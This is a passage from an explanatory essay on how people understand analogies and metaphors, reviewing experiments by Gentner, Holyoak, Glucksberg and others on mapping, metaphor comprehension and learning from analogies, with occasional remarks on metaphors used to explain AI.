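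Neither result isolates systematicity, because a story with a matching plot has more matches of every kind. Clement and Gentner (1991), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, designed materials to separate systematicity from the number of matches. They invented creatures called Tams, which live on rock and grind minerals from it with their underbellies. Two facts about the Tams matter, and each has a cause. They sometimes stop using their underbellies, because they have used up the minerals in one spot and have to move. And they can't feed on a new rock, because their underbellies have adapted to the old one.

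The target was a group of robots that use probes to gather data from planets. The robots sometimes stopped using their probes and couldn't use them on a new planet, but only one of these facts had the same kind of cause as the matching fact about the Tams. In one version, the robots' probes had adapted to a single planet, as the Tams' underbellies had to a single rock, but the robots stopped probing because their computers overheated. In the other version, the robots stopped probing for the same kind of reason as the Tams, but couldn't use their probes on a new planet for a different reason. A general preference for one of the facts therefore couldn't explain the results.

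In the first experiment, 24 students read both passages and rated how well each fact supported the analogy, from 1 to 7. Across four such pairs of passages, the fact with a matching cause averaged 6.28 and the other fact averaged 4.88. Another 24 students read only about the target and rated how important the facts were. Their ratings for the two facts were almost the same, 5.22 and 5.31.

Clement and Gentner's second experiment is closer to what an explainer hopes for. They removed both facts from the target passage and asked students to predict something new about it from the analogy. Students predicted the fact whose cause matched in 53% of cases and the other fact in 12%. In a third experiment, where students had to rely on their memory of the source, the figures were 53% and 22%.

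Students showed no preference on one of the three passages in that last experiment. They had also understood that passage worst. On a short test about the source, 42% made a mistake, nearly always about a cause. This fits the theory, though it is an explanation after the fact. It also suggests that a hearer who knows what happens in the source, but not why, will get much less out of an analogy.

Some students who chose the "wrong" fact in the first experiment defended it with a cause that wasn't in the passage about the target. For instance, they said the robots were specialised for one planet, though this wasn't in their version. They seem to have filled in the target from the source without noticing.

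These experiments are good evidence that people prefer connected systems, at least when the text states the causes and readers have no prior beliefs about the subject, as with Tams. The participants were all students at one university.

### What the comparison is for

Suppose one person uses the dog-breeding analogy to show that developers don't design an AI system's inner workings. Another uses it to argue that people have bred wolves into loyal companions and can make machines loyal too. Both speakers use the same source and target, and both rely on a connected system of causes, but they have different purposes.

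In an early theory, the psychologist Keith Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". Clement and Gentner's results count against that definition taken alone, because their students agreed on which facts to carry over even though they had no problem to solve and no point to prove. By then Holyoak had already changed his mind. He and the philosopher Paul Thagard developed the multiconstraint theory, in which three preferences jointly shape a mapping: people prefer to match similar things, to keep the structure parallel, and to find matches that serve their purpose.

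In Holyoak and Thagard's program, each possible match is a node in a network. Matches that fit together strengthen each other, and rival matches weaken each other. Matches that pair similar concepts or matter to the goal get extra support. The network runs until the strengths stop changing. None of these three pressures is absolute, so a match that would break the one-to-one rule in Gentner's theory only becomes less likely, and it can still succeed with enough support from elsewhere.

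This makes it easier to explain why people sometimes accept untidy mappings, and why two people can understand the same comparison differently. Gentner's theory can account for purpose too. As Clement and Gentner describe her view, goals affect how people think of the source and target before matching, and which inferences they keep afterwards, while the matching depends on structure. The two theories will often predict the same final answer, so experiments that record only the answer can't easily distinguish between them.

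### The surgeon and the butcher

"This surgeon is a butcher" is harder for both theories to explain. The surgeon is easily matched to the butcher, the patient to the carcass and the scalpel to the cleaver. Hearers conclude that the surgeon is incompetent, but butchers are usually good at cutting up meat, so the incompetence can't carry over from the source. It isn't part of the ordinary idea of a surgeon either.

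The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner developed a theory that covers cases like this, called conceptual blending. They propose that people combine parts of both subjects into a third imagined scene, the blend, and reason about it. In this example the patient and the aim of healing come from surgery, while the way of cutting comes from butchery. The judgement of incompetence comes from the clash between them, because a method suited to taking apart a dead animal would be disastrous for a living patient. The conclusion can therefore be something that was true of neither subject.

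The example is a little weaker than it looks, because English speakers already use "butcher" for anyone who botches a job, and a hearer may remember that meaning. The blend might then explain only where the meaning came from. Gibbs allows that conceptual metaphors may have the same limit.

A bigger difficulty is that blending theory sets few limits on what people take from each side. Once we know what a sentence means, we can nearly always describe a blend that produces that meaning. Critics, including Gibbs, have complained that this makes the theory hard to test. By contrast, Clement and Gentner could use structure-mapping to predict which fact the students would choose.

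### Who writes the descriptions?

Before the program could match the atom to the solar system, somebody had to choose a few facts about each and write them down. That person used the same word, "attracts", for two different forces. Making these choices was arguably most of the work of seeing the analogy.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) attacked the whole approach on this ground. They argued that perceiving a situation can't be separated from thinking about it, so no separate part of the mind could supply "ready-made" descriptions for a matching process to use. Hofstadter later accused Holyoak and Thagard of reducing real situations to a "tiny, frozen caricature". He and Melanie Mitchell had built a rival program, Copycat, which develops its own descriptions while it looks for a match. It works only on strings of letters, in puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change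 to?"

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied that their descriptions contain irrelevant and misleading facts as well as useful ones, and that some are much larger than anything Copycat handles. Other programs had generated some of these descriptions for other tasks. Their best example is PHINEAS, a program that uses the matching engine as one component. Given a hot brick cooling in cold water and no theory of heat, PHINEAS searched its memory for something that behaved similarly and found water flowing between two containers until the pressures were equal. It proposed a new process, in effect heat flow, and then worked out the missing details. PHINEAS alternates between building a description and matching it, so the two can interact without being the same process.

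That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the engine works only on hand-picked descriptions. But it doesn't explain where people's descriptions come from, and the theory needs someone to have already noticed that two relations are the same. An earlier test by Falkenhainer and colleagues shows how much the engine's results depend on this. They gave it a comparison between water flow and heat flow, for which it normally found 14 local matches and three interpretations. When they let it match any relation with any other, regardless of name, it found 74 local matches and 26 interpretations. Four interpretations tied for best, and one of them paired the diameter of a beaker with the fact that coffee is a liquid.

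Clement and Gentner's experiments have a similar limit, since the passages spelled out the causes. Outside the laboratory, hearers bring their own descriptions, which may be wrong. Bach imagines someone who thinks the sun's heat moves the planets. For this person, HOTTER THAN belongs to the connected system, so by Gentner's rules it should carry over to the atom. Bach suggests that such people may revise their idea of the solar system while comparing it with the atom, which psychologists call re-representation. To do this, they must know enough about the atom to notice a poor fit.

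### Where researchers now agree

In the 2025 encyclopedia article, Gentner describes broad agreement that people match two subjects by lining up similar relations and pairing objects by the roles they play. Bach compares "salmon eat minnows" with "humans eat salmon". People pair the salmon in the first sentence with the humans in the second because both do the eating, even though salmon appear in both sentences. Gentner adds that mapping gets harder when objects look alike but don't correspond, as with the salmon here. She may slightly overstate the consensus, since much of it is her own theory, but Bach reports a similar convergence.

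She also lists three tests for an inference once someone has drawn it. It has to be consistent with the mapping, it mustn't contradict what the person knows about the target, and it should be relevant to the goal, if there is one. The last test gives purpose some of the importance Holyoak wanted for it.

Researchers still disagree about whether causal analogies need a process of their own. Holyoak and a colleague have argued that they do, because people use causes to predict whether something will happen. Gentner's side thinks one process covers every case. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) report that one-to-one matching and systematicity appear in tasks from visual perception to reasoning, although people compare pictures much faster than they work through an analogy in a debate.

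Researchers agree that when people line up two subjects, they tend to notice differences between parts that play the same role in each, which can help them reject false inferences. A physics student who compares the atom with the solar system will probably notice that charge does in the atom what gravity does in the solar system, and so reject the idea that gravity holds the atom together. Someone who has never heard of electric charge has only gravity to put in that role.

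## What happens in the mind when someone hears a metaphor?

A physics student may spend several minutes comparing the atom with the solar system. But people understand a short, familiar metaphor such as "my lawyer is a shark" in about two seconds, and psychologists disagree about whether this involves any comparison.

On the comparison view, hearers treat the sentence as a small analogy. They line up what they know about the lawyer with what they know about sharks, then apply another trait of sharks to the lawyer, perhaps not letting go. Structure-mapping theory explains metaphors this way.

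In 1990 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed that hearers put the lawyer in a class instead of comparing the lawyer with the fish. The sentence works like "a whale is a mammal", and the lawyer inherits the properties of the class. English has no everyday word for the class of vicious, predatory beings, so speakers borrow the name of a typical member. Glucksberg says in *The psycholinguistics of metaphor* that "shark" can stand for any such being.

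Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), argue that people both compare and categorise, at different stages in a metaphor's life. When a metaphor is new, hearers have to compare the two things. If speakers keep applying the same word to new targets, and hearers keep finding the same thing in common, that shared pattern becomes a second meaning of the word. "Roadblock" presumably once meant only a barrier across a road, and now it also means anything that stops you reaching a goal. "Shark" has also gained a second meaning, so someone who hears "my lawyer is a shark" can simply categorise the lawyer. Someone who heard "my lawyer is a glacier" would probably have to compare the lawyer with a glacier.

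| Account | What hearers do with "my lawyer is a shark" | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Match the lawyer with the animal, then draw inferences | Swapping the two terms makes no difference at first, only once people start drawing inferences |
| Categorisation | Put the lawyer in the class of predatory beings | Swapping the terms matters from the start, and people can categorise even a new metaphor |
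| Career of metaphor | Use the class, because this meaning of "shark" is familiar | New comparisons are easier to understand with "like", and familiar ones without it |

### A child is a snowflake

Glucksberg and Keysar were reacting to older comparison theories, in which a metaphor picks out the features that two things share. These theories don't explain why nobody takes "my lawyer is a shark" to mean that both are alive. They also imply that "my shark is a lawyer" should mean the same thing, because sharing features is mutual. And the most important feature, being predatory, isn't strictly shared, because lawyers don't literally hunt prey.

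Categorisation explains all this neatly. "A mammal is a whale" fails for the same reason as the reversed metaphor, and an abstract class of predators can include both kinds of predation. Structure-mapping can also explain it, since it matches connected relations and carries inferences in only one direction.

Bowdle and Gentner's main objection to categorisation is that the source often doesn't suggest any particular class. For example, "a child is a snowflake" means that every child is unique, while "youth is a snowflake" means that youth doesn't last. Someone who has heard only the word "snowflake" can't know which class to form.

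Glucksberg and colleagues had already revised the theory to allow for this. In their revision, the source suggests several classes, and the target indicates which kinds of property would be informative about the target. Bowdle and Gentner reply that the hearer would then have to do too much, keeping in mind the separate classes of unique, short-lived, delicate, white and wintry things and then suppressing all but one. They think a direct comparison of the child with the snowflake is simpler.

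The two sides are now closer than their names imply. Both say the target helps select the meaning, and Bowdle and Gentner think that categorising, like comparing, works by aligning things. The two sides still disagree about whether hearers match the lawyer with the animal itself or with an abstract class named after it.

### Some jobs are jails

Many philosophers and linguists used to assume that listeners try the literal meaning first and look for another only if it makes no sense. *Sam Glucksberg, Speaking Figuratively*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on a talk by Glucksberg, describes how he tested this with a variant of the Stroop task. In the original task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they slow down if the word spells a different colour, because they can't help reading it.

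In a 1982 study, Glucksberg, Gildea and Bookin asked people to judge whether sentences were literally true. Some were true ("Some birds are robins"), some were plainly false ("Some birds are apples"), and others were false but made sense as metaphors ("Some jobs are jails"). People took longer to reject the metaphors than the plainly false sentences, which suggests they couldn't ignore the metaphorical meaning even though it didn't help with the task.

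So people don't wait for the literal meaning to fail. But either a comparison or a categorisation could have caused the delay.

Wolff and Gentner later repeated the test with metaphors that work much better in one direction. People preferred sentences like "A brain is a warehouse" to their reversed forms 92% of the time. Yet the reversed metaphors took just as long to reject as the originals. This is hard to explain with the categorisation account, because "brain" isn't a familiar name for any class that warehouses might belong to.

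Wolff and Gentner (2011), in *Structure-Mapping in Metaphor Comprehension*, then tested the timing more directly. In their first experiment, people saw a sentence for either 1,200 or 1,800 milliseconds and had to decide quickly whether it was comprehensible. Some sentences were metaphors, either in their normal order ("Some jobs are jails") or reversed ("Some jails are jobs"). Others were literal sentences or scrambled ones such as "Some rumors are jails". The scrambled sentences were included to check that people had begun to understand anything by the deadline. If they hadn't, finding no difference between the two orders would mean nothing.

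Wolff and Gentner found that people preferred the normal order late in processing but had no preference early on, as the comparison view predicts. This counts against theories in which "shark" and "lawyer" have different roles from the beginning. Some doubt remains, because a person who has to answer very fast may notice that jobs and jails go together without yet having aligned anything. Wolff and Gentner ran two further experiments on whether existing associations in memory could explain the result, and they still favour alignment.

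*The role of suppression and enhancement in understanding metaphors*, by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues, is better evidence that hearers select relevant properties quickly than that they select them by forming a class. People read a sentence that used "shark" metaphorically and then verified a fact about sharks. Compared with people who had read a baseline sentence, they were faster to confirm that sharks are tenacious and slower to confirm that sharks are good swimmers. The metaphor had apparently made the literal fish harder to think about. This fits categorisation, but Bowdle and Gentner also expect hearers to suppress whatever doesn't fit the alignment, such as swimming when a lawyer is called a shark.

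### With "like" and without it

Bowdle and Gentner used grammar to find out whether people understand metaphors by comparing or by categorising. A simile has the same form as a comparison, such as "a sparrow is like a robin", while a metaphor has the same form as a statement that puts something in a class, such as "a sparrow is a bird". They reasoned that a simile therefore prompts people to compare and a metaphor prompts them to categorise.

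They first asked 16 students which form sounded more natural, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer "like") to 10 (strongly prefer the form without it). New figurative sentences such as "a mind is (like) a kitchen" averaged 2.81, about the same as literal comparisons. Familiar ones such as "a soldier is (like) a pawn" averaged 4.35. This shift was in the predicted direction, though students still leaned slightly towards "like" for familiar sentences. True statements of category, such as "pepper is a spice", averaged 8.99.

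Then 32 other students read sentences on a screen and pressed a key as soon as they understood each one.

| | With "like" | Without "like" |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2,871 ms | 3,245 ms |
| Familiar | 2,257 ms | 2,063 ms |

The career of metaphor theory predicts this reversal. The advantage for familiar metaphors was reliable across students but not across sentences, so it may depend on which sentences Bowdle and Gentner chose. The students also typed what each sentence meant. An answer such as "both obsessions and tumors grow inside you" suggests a comparison, and Bowdle and Gentner expected more of these for familiar similes than for familiar metaphors. The rates were 26% for the similes and 22% for the metaphors, which was not a reliable difference.

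In their last experiment, they tried to make a new metaphor familiar within an hour. Some of the 48 students read that an acrobat is like a butterfly and that a figure skater is like a butterfly, then completed a similar third sentence. After a 20-minute break, they chose between "a ballerina is a butterfly" and "a ballerina is like a butterfly". The preference for the form without "like" was 3.87 after these comparisons, up from a baseline of 3.52 for source words that students hadn't seen before. Students who had instead read literal comparisons, such as "a moth is like a butterfly", stayed near the baseline at 3.62. The effect is small, but it is the only direct evidence in the article that repeated comparison produces the shift. Students who had seen the source word only after "like" became more willing to drop "like", the opposite of what we would expect from simple repetition.

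Glucksberg and Haught (2006), in *Can Florida Become Like the Next Florida?*, looked for new metaphors that people would categorise straight away. They had noticed that "WorldCom will be the next Enron" makes sense, while "WorldCom will be like the next Enron" is odd, because there is no next Enron to compare it with. So they took Bowdle and Gentner's 16 new metaphors and added to each an adjective that fits only the target, changing "a newspaper is a telescope", for example, to "a newspaper is a daily telescope".

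The 16 students were again faster on the original sentences with "like" (3,318 milliseconds against 3,786), but they were faster on the altered sentences without it (4,535 against 5,171), although these were just as new. This refutes the claim that "like" always helps with a new metaphor. It is weaker evidence that people categorised the altered ones. The students took longer over these than over anything else in the experiment, and "like a daily telescope" may just be a confusing phrase. A reader could also compare a newspaper with an ordinary telescope and treat "daily" as a hint that the sentence is describing the newspaper.

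Glucksberg and Haught think that what matters is a metaphor's aptness, meaning how well the source captures something important about the target. Bowdle and Gentner's familiar sentences were also more apt, averaging 6.54 out of 10 against 4.18 for the new ones. But Bowdle and Gentner had also compared their most apt new sentences with their least apt familiar ones, which had similar ratings, and the pattern remained.

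Other researchers found something different. In *Roosters, robins, and alarm clocks*, Jones and Estes (2006) found that aptness predicted whether people preferred the metaphor to the simile and how fast they understood it, while the familiarity of the source's figurative meaning did not reliably predict either. In *Processing metaphor*, Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues controlled for aptness and found that this familiarity had no clear effect on which form people preferred. In *On the Impact of Aptness, Conventionality and Familiarity on Metaphor Processing*, Rákosi used meta-analysis because the experiments conflict and researchers don't agree on how to measure any of these properties.

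Ratings of aptness and familiarity tend to rise together, which makes the two hard to separate. People may also call a metaphor apt because they found it easy to understand, in which case aptness can't explain why it was easy. The career of metaphor theory is probably right that words acquire figurative classes through use, but familiarity alone doesn't determine how someone will understand a given sentence.

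### Reasoning or vocabulary?

Holyoak and Dušan Stamenković reviewed the evidence in *Metaphor Comprehension* (2018) and concluded that no single account covers every kind of metaphor. People seem to understand simple metaphors mostly by combining the meanings of the words, and are more likely to use analogical reasoning when a metaphor is complex or literary. The reviewers found the least support for the idea that hearers routinely use conceptual metaphors such as ARGUMENT IS WAR. They also noted that much of the research relies on short "X is a Y" sentences without context.

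Comparing people with different abilities can test this without relying on reaction times. If understanding a metaphor takes analogical reasoning, people who reason well should do better at it. If it mostly takes knowing and combining word meanings, verbal knowledge should matter more. Stamenković, Nicholas Ichien and Holyoak tested this with college students in 2019. They measured reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes, and verbal knowledge with tests of vocabulary and of similarities between words. Verbal knowledge predicted how well students understood metaphors in general. Reasoning ability made an additional difference mainly for harder metaphors, especially those from literature.

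The same researchers tested how context affects understanding in *Individual Differences in Comprehension of Contextualized Metaphors* (2020). Students read literary metaphors alone, after a passage that supported the metaphorical meaning, or after one that supported a literal reading. Passages supporting the metaphorical meaning improved understanding, while those supporting a literal reading made it worse. Verbal knowledge predicted understanding more strongly when the passage supported the metaphorical meaning. Context apparently helps people work out what a metaphor means, but it may help people with large vocabularies most.

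These studies are correlational, and people who reason well also tend to have large vocabularies. Still, the results fit the idea that one person may understand a metaphor easily while another has to reason it out.

### Does "shark" mean anything except a fish?

Psychologists usually assume that a metaphor has a meaning and ask how people find it. Philosophers have disputed whether there is one to find.

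Max Black, in his 1955 essay *Metaphor*, argued that the two subjects of a metaphor interact. When hearers encounter his example, "man is a wolf", they apply to people what he called the commonplaces about wolves, which are things people generally believe about them, true or not. Black compared this to looking at the night sky through smoked glass with some lines left clear. The viewer sees only the stars behind the lines, and sees them arranged by the lines. Calling people wolves also makes wolves seem more human. Black thought that a literal paraphrase would lose some of the insight, because it would have to spell out every implication and give them all the same weight.

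In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), Donald Davidson argued that metaphors have no special meaning beyond their literal one. On his view, "my lawyer is a shark" means that the lawyer is a shark, which is false. The sentence can still make someone notice things about the lawyer, just as a joke or a bump on the head can make someone notice a fact without expressing it. He gave two main reasons. First, if the metaphor gave "shark" a second meaning, the word would simply be ambiguous, and there would be no difference between a live metaphor and a dead one. Second, there is no limit to what a good metaphor may lead people to notice, and much of it can't be put into sentences.

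Davidson's view has trouble explaining how people can disagree over a metaphor. When one person calls a lawyer a shark and another answers, "No, he isn't, he settled for half," they seem to be arguing about a definite claim, and it isn't that the lawyer is literally a shark. Davidson could say that the claim is part of what the speaker does with the words rather than what the words mean, but he would then be conceding that metaphors can communicate claims.

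Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory, take that route in *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors* (2008). They hold that hearers adjust the meanings of words all the time. A diner who says "this steak is raw" usually means that it is undercooked. In the same way, a hearer adjusts "shark" to a temporary concept that includes some lawyers, and stops when the interpretation is relevant enough to have been worth the effort. "Shark" therefore doesn't need a second entry in the dictionary. Sperber and Wilson explain the open-endedness of metaphor as weak communication, in which speakers encourage a range of conclusions without committing themselves to any particular one. The hearer takes some of the responsibility for the conclusions they draw.

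Sperber and Wilson's account is close to Glucksberg's, except that they think understanding a metaphor takes no special mental process. Robyn Carston, who also works in relevance theory, thinks their account doesn't cover every metaphor. She argues that with a long or poetic one, people may keep the literal picture in mind and explore it.

Timing experiments can't settle the dispute with Davidson, because he was writing about what words mean and could accept any account of what happens in the hearer's head. But weak communication is a real problem with metaphors about risk. Someone who calls AI "a time bomb" suggests that disaster is likely, and can later say they only meant that the harm would be delayed.

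### Must people notice a metaphor?

Bowdle and Gentner cite a count of television programmes in which speakers used about one distinct metaphor for every 25 words. If hearers understand the familiar ones by categorising, they may rarely make comparisons. In 2008 the linguist Gerard Steen called this the paradox of metaphor, meaning that people may not process most metaphors in language as metaphors.

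Steen's solution is to single out what he calls deliberate metaphors, with which a speaker asks the hearer to look at the target from the standpoint of the source. Someone who says "Imagine her thesis as a castle, with one wall missing" is asking for this, unlike someone who says "She defended her thesis". Writers can ask for it by using "like" or "imagine", or by continuing the metaphor over several sentences. Steen expects people to make a comparison when the wording draws their attention to the source in this way, even if they never think "that's a metaphor".

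Gibbs objects that researchers can't tell a speaker's intentions from a text, and that fresh metaphors often come to people without planning. He also doubts that hearers process deliberate metaphors differently from others. Steen's view therefore remains more a hypothesis than a finding. The experiment with jobs and jails shows that people can take in a metaphorical meaning while trying to judge something else, though not whether they do it by comparing a job with a jail. So people don't have to notice a metaphor to understand it.

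### When the hearer knows too little

In all these accounts, the hearer needs some knowledge of the source. The psychologist Albert Katz gives the example of comparing someone's romance to Romeo and Juliet. Most people will think of a passionate love that ends in tragedy. Fewer people know the story of Abelard and Heloise, and a hearer who doesn't know it can't tell which of several possible relationships is meant. That hearer may guess without realising it.

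To understand a metaphor, listeners need only the popular beliefs about its source, which Black calls commonplaces. Popular beliefs about sharks are enough to understand "a shark of a lawyer", even if those beliefs are inaccurate. An explainer with expert knowledge of the source has a problem, because the audience will draw on the popular beliefs instead.

To understand a metaphor, the hearer needs to know something about the target as well as the source. People can tell the two snowflake metaphors apart because they already know something about children and about youth. Most hearers know much less about AI, so "AI is a child" is harder to interpret. Someone who knows how developers train AI systems may take it to mean that a system picks up habits nobody meant to teach it. Someone else may conclude that AI is innocent, or that it will grow out of its faults. When hearers know little about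 the target, the surrounding sentences have to show which meaning is intended, and the 2020 study suggests that they can also mislead people.

Familiar metaphors cause less confusion, but hearers may get less out of them. People probably understand "trained" without picturing a dog. Similarly, they may hear that AI is a time bomb and learn only that the speaker is worried. To learn anything about how the harm would happen, they would have to compare AI with an actual bomb. They might then notice that the comparison doesn't fit the worry about unintended goals, because somebody built the bomb to go off.

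## Do analogies help people understand an unfamiliar mechanism?

Analogies often help people understand an unfamiliar mechanism, but people can also fail to use a good analogy, or learn a mistake from it that is hard to correct. For example, people who compare the atom with the solar system may still get the atom wrong. Psychologists have tested what people learn from analogies since about 1980, mostly with students and on subjects with right and wrong answers.

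### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to full strength only where they meet. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave the puzzle to 50 students with no help, and only four found this solution.

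Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from many directions, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off. Small groups can pass safely, so the general divides the army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all arrive at once. The story doesn't mention medicine, but the fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays.

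| What students read before the puzzle | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Parade story, with a hint to use it | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story only, no hint | 17 | 41% |

(The percentages include partial solutions.)

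In the parade story, the general sends soldiers down every road to put on a display for a dictator. The manoeuvre is the same as in the fortress story, but the reason for it is different, and fewer students applied it to the tumour. We would expect this if people prefer to map connected systems of causes.

The hint made a large difference, although students were told only that a story might help, not how. Of the 15 students who read three stories and got no hint, probably only one noticed the connection and used it. The others hadn't forgotten the fortress story. Students in both groups had just written it out from memory and remembered about the same amount, and all 27 recalled that the roads were like spokes on a wheel.

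The story also made students less likely to suggest some other solutions. Among those who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who read the fortress story. In an earlier experiment, one student said he liked his first solution so much that "it's hard to come up with any others". Giving people one vivid comparison for AI may likewise make it harder for them to think of remedies that don't fit it.

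People can also carry over bad solutions. In another experiment, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Many proposed sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Of these students, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. That wouldn't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Some students may have known this, since Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students had rejected.

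### Why the right analogy doesn't come to mind

In the early studies that Gentner reviews, people given a new problem mostly recalled cases that were similar on the surface, and seldom recalled cases that worked the same way. A problem about a tumour, for example, is more likely to remind people of hospitals than of a military problem that works the same way.

Critics objected that memorising a psychologist's stories is nothing like ordinary life. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found that people came up with many more analogies when they had to make a persuasive argument. But those people might have invented the analogies on the spot rather than remembered them. To check this, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue by analogy about a situation that always had the same underlying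 pattern as one of the films. 70% used the film when the situation also looked like it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't.

Relying on looks makes some sense, since things that look alike often work alike. People who know a subject well are better at recalling cases that share only a pattern with the one at hand. Novick and Holyoak (1991) found that students' expertise in mathematics, but not their general ability at analogies, predicted how well they transferred a solution from one problem to another.

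An explainer avoids the problem at first by naming the source and the target together, but it comes back when hearers have to think about a new case on their own. Someone who learned about AI training through dog breeding might read a month later about an AI agent that misbehaved and think of a film about a robot instead, because the robot looks more like the agent than a dog does.

### Water, mice and electric circuits

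The fortress story gives students a solution to copy, but someone learning a mechanism needs to be able to work out things the explainer never mentioned. Donnelly and McDaniel's *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* compared teaching a concept with a literal text and with an analogy. Across four experiments, people answered questions about basic details more accurately after the literal text, but did better on questions that required an inference after the analogy. An explainer therefore probably needs both a literal account and an analogy.

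If people reason with analogies and don't just talk with them, different analogies for the same thing should also lead to different inferences. People often describe electricity, for example, as flowing water or as a crowd moving through passages. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) tested whether the analogy a person uses affects their predictions about a circuit.

In a simple circuit, a battery drives current through a resistor, which hinders it. The current is the battery's voltage divided by the resistance, I = V/R. Suppose each battery supplies 6 volts and each resistor has a resistance of 3 ohms.

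| Circuit | Calculation | Current |
|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 amps |
| Two batteries in a row | 12 ÷ 3 | 4 amps |
| Two batteries side by side | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 amps |
| Two resistors in a row | 6 ÷ 6 | 1 amp |
| Two resistors side by side | 6 ÷ 3 through each | 4 amps |

Beginners tend to assume that adding a battery increases the current and adding a resistor reduces it. That is true when the parts are connected in a row, but not when they are connected side by side ("in parallel").

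Thinking of electricity as water should help people understand batteries. If a battery is like a reservoir, its voltage is like the water pressure at the bottom, which depends on the height of the water. Putting one reservoir on top of another doubles the height and so the pressure. Two reservoirs side by side are no higher than one, so the water flows no faster, although it lasts longer.

Imagining electric current as a crowd should help people reason about resistors, because a resistor is then like a gate. People get through two gates in a row more slowly than through one, but two gates side by side let twice as many through. Someone who imagines water is more likely to see a resistor as an obstacle and conclude that two must be worse than one. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed made this mistake about two resistors side by side, then got the right answer when the interviewer suggested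 imagining a crowd. The water analogy also supports the right answer, since real water would flow faster through two narrow pipes side by side than through one, but people find that inference harder to see.

In the first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave 36 students problems about circuits and then asked how they had pictured electricity. Those who had imagined water did better on batteries than on resistors, while those who had imagined moving objects did better on resistors. The result comes from only 15 students, because Gentner and Gentner left out anyone who had switched between pictures, and anyone who had imagined water but didn't understand how reservoirs behave. They report the result as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic of 4.53 is slightly below the 4.67 needed for a sample of this size.

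In the second experiment, 18 people each learned one of three analogies for an electric circuit. Two compared it to flowing water, with either a reservoir or a pump as the battery. In the third, mice ran through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. As predicted, the mouse analogy helped people reason about resistors. People in the mouse group answered that two resistors side by side carry at least as much current as one 93% of the time, compared with 63% in the water groups. This is a lenient standard, since the current actually doubles. The mouse group also did better on a stricter task, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

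The other prediction failed. People who had learned about reservoirs did no better than the others on batteries side by side. Gentner and Gentner found that only 35% of the reservoir group's answers to questions about water itself were right. In later interviews, even people with a college education thought that water flows strongly near its source and gets weaker along the pipe. They made the same mistake about electric current, which is equally strong at every point in a simple circuit. The analogy couldn't supply the knowledge about water that people lacked.

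That is probably not the whole explanation, because the mice group understood its own source no better. Only 32% of its answers about mice were right, yet on one task it did better than any other group on batteries side by side. Each group had only five to seven people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Taber's *Current only slows down at the resistor* describes the same problem in Amy, a Year 10 pupil (aged 14 or 15) who had learned to think of current as flowing water. She misunderstood what water does in a pipe, and reasoned from that to a wrong idea of what current does in a circuit.

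The bathtub analogy could fail in the same way, because having run a bath doesn't guarantee that people understand how the water level changes, just as using taps didn't guarantee that the people in Gentner and Gentner's study understood reservoirs. But a tub is simpler than a pair of reservoirs, so more people may understand it well enough to reason about carbon dioxide. An explainer can check by asking about the water level in the tub before asking about the atmosphere. The dog-breeding analogy needs the same check, because someone who believes that breeders get exactly the dog they want will learn the wrong lesson about AI training.

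### Medical students and the plumbing

Even people who understand the source of an analogy well can go wrong if they rely on it for too long. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, studied medical students, whose teachers often compare the circulation of blood to household plumbing. The comparison is good for explaining why narrow vessels resist blood flow. But household pipes are rigid and the pressure in them is steady, so the analogy leaves out two other kinds of opposition to flow, which arise because vessels stretch and because the heart has to accelerate the blood at every beat.

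The students knew that blood vessels stretch, but they assumed that stretching mattered only because it made a vessel wider, which let them keep thinking about resistance in pipes. They similarly confused the density of blood, which affects how hard it is to accelerate, with its thickness, which affects resistance. They made these mistakes even though most of them had heard a complete account of the subject.

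Students also misunderstood heart failure. A failing heart gets bigger because it is failing, and the cause of the failure lies in the processes that activate the muscle. Students often compared the enlarged heart to a saggy balloon that has lost its strength through stretching, and concluded that the heart fails because it has stretched too far. The balloon resembles a failing heart but doesn't explain why it fails, so the students came up with their own explanation.

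Single words can have the same effect. In physiology, "compliance" means how easily a vessel stretches. Some students took it in its everyday sense and imagined vessels surrendering to the blood, or obeying orders from the nervous system.

Spiro and colleagues describe eight ways an analogy can mislead, and argue that all eight lead students to reduce the new subject to the familiar one. They also say that warnings aren't enough. Teachers and textbooks often explained where an analogy didn't apply, but over time students remembered only the analogy.

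These are careful observations by people who taught the subject, but they don't establish that the analogies caused the mistakes. The examples came up in open-ended discussions that were mostly about something else, and no comparison group had learned about blood flow without the plumbing analogy. Some students had also thought of the bad analogies themselves, so they might have misunderstood the heart whatever their teachers said.

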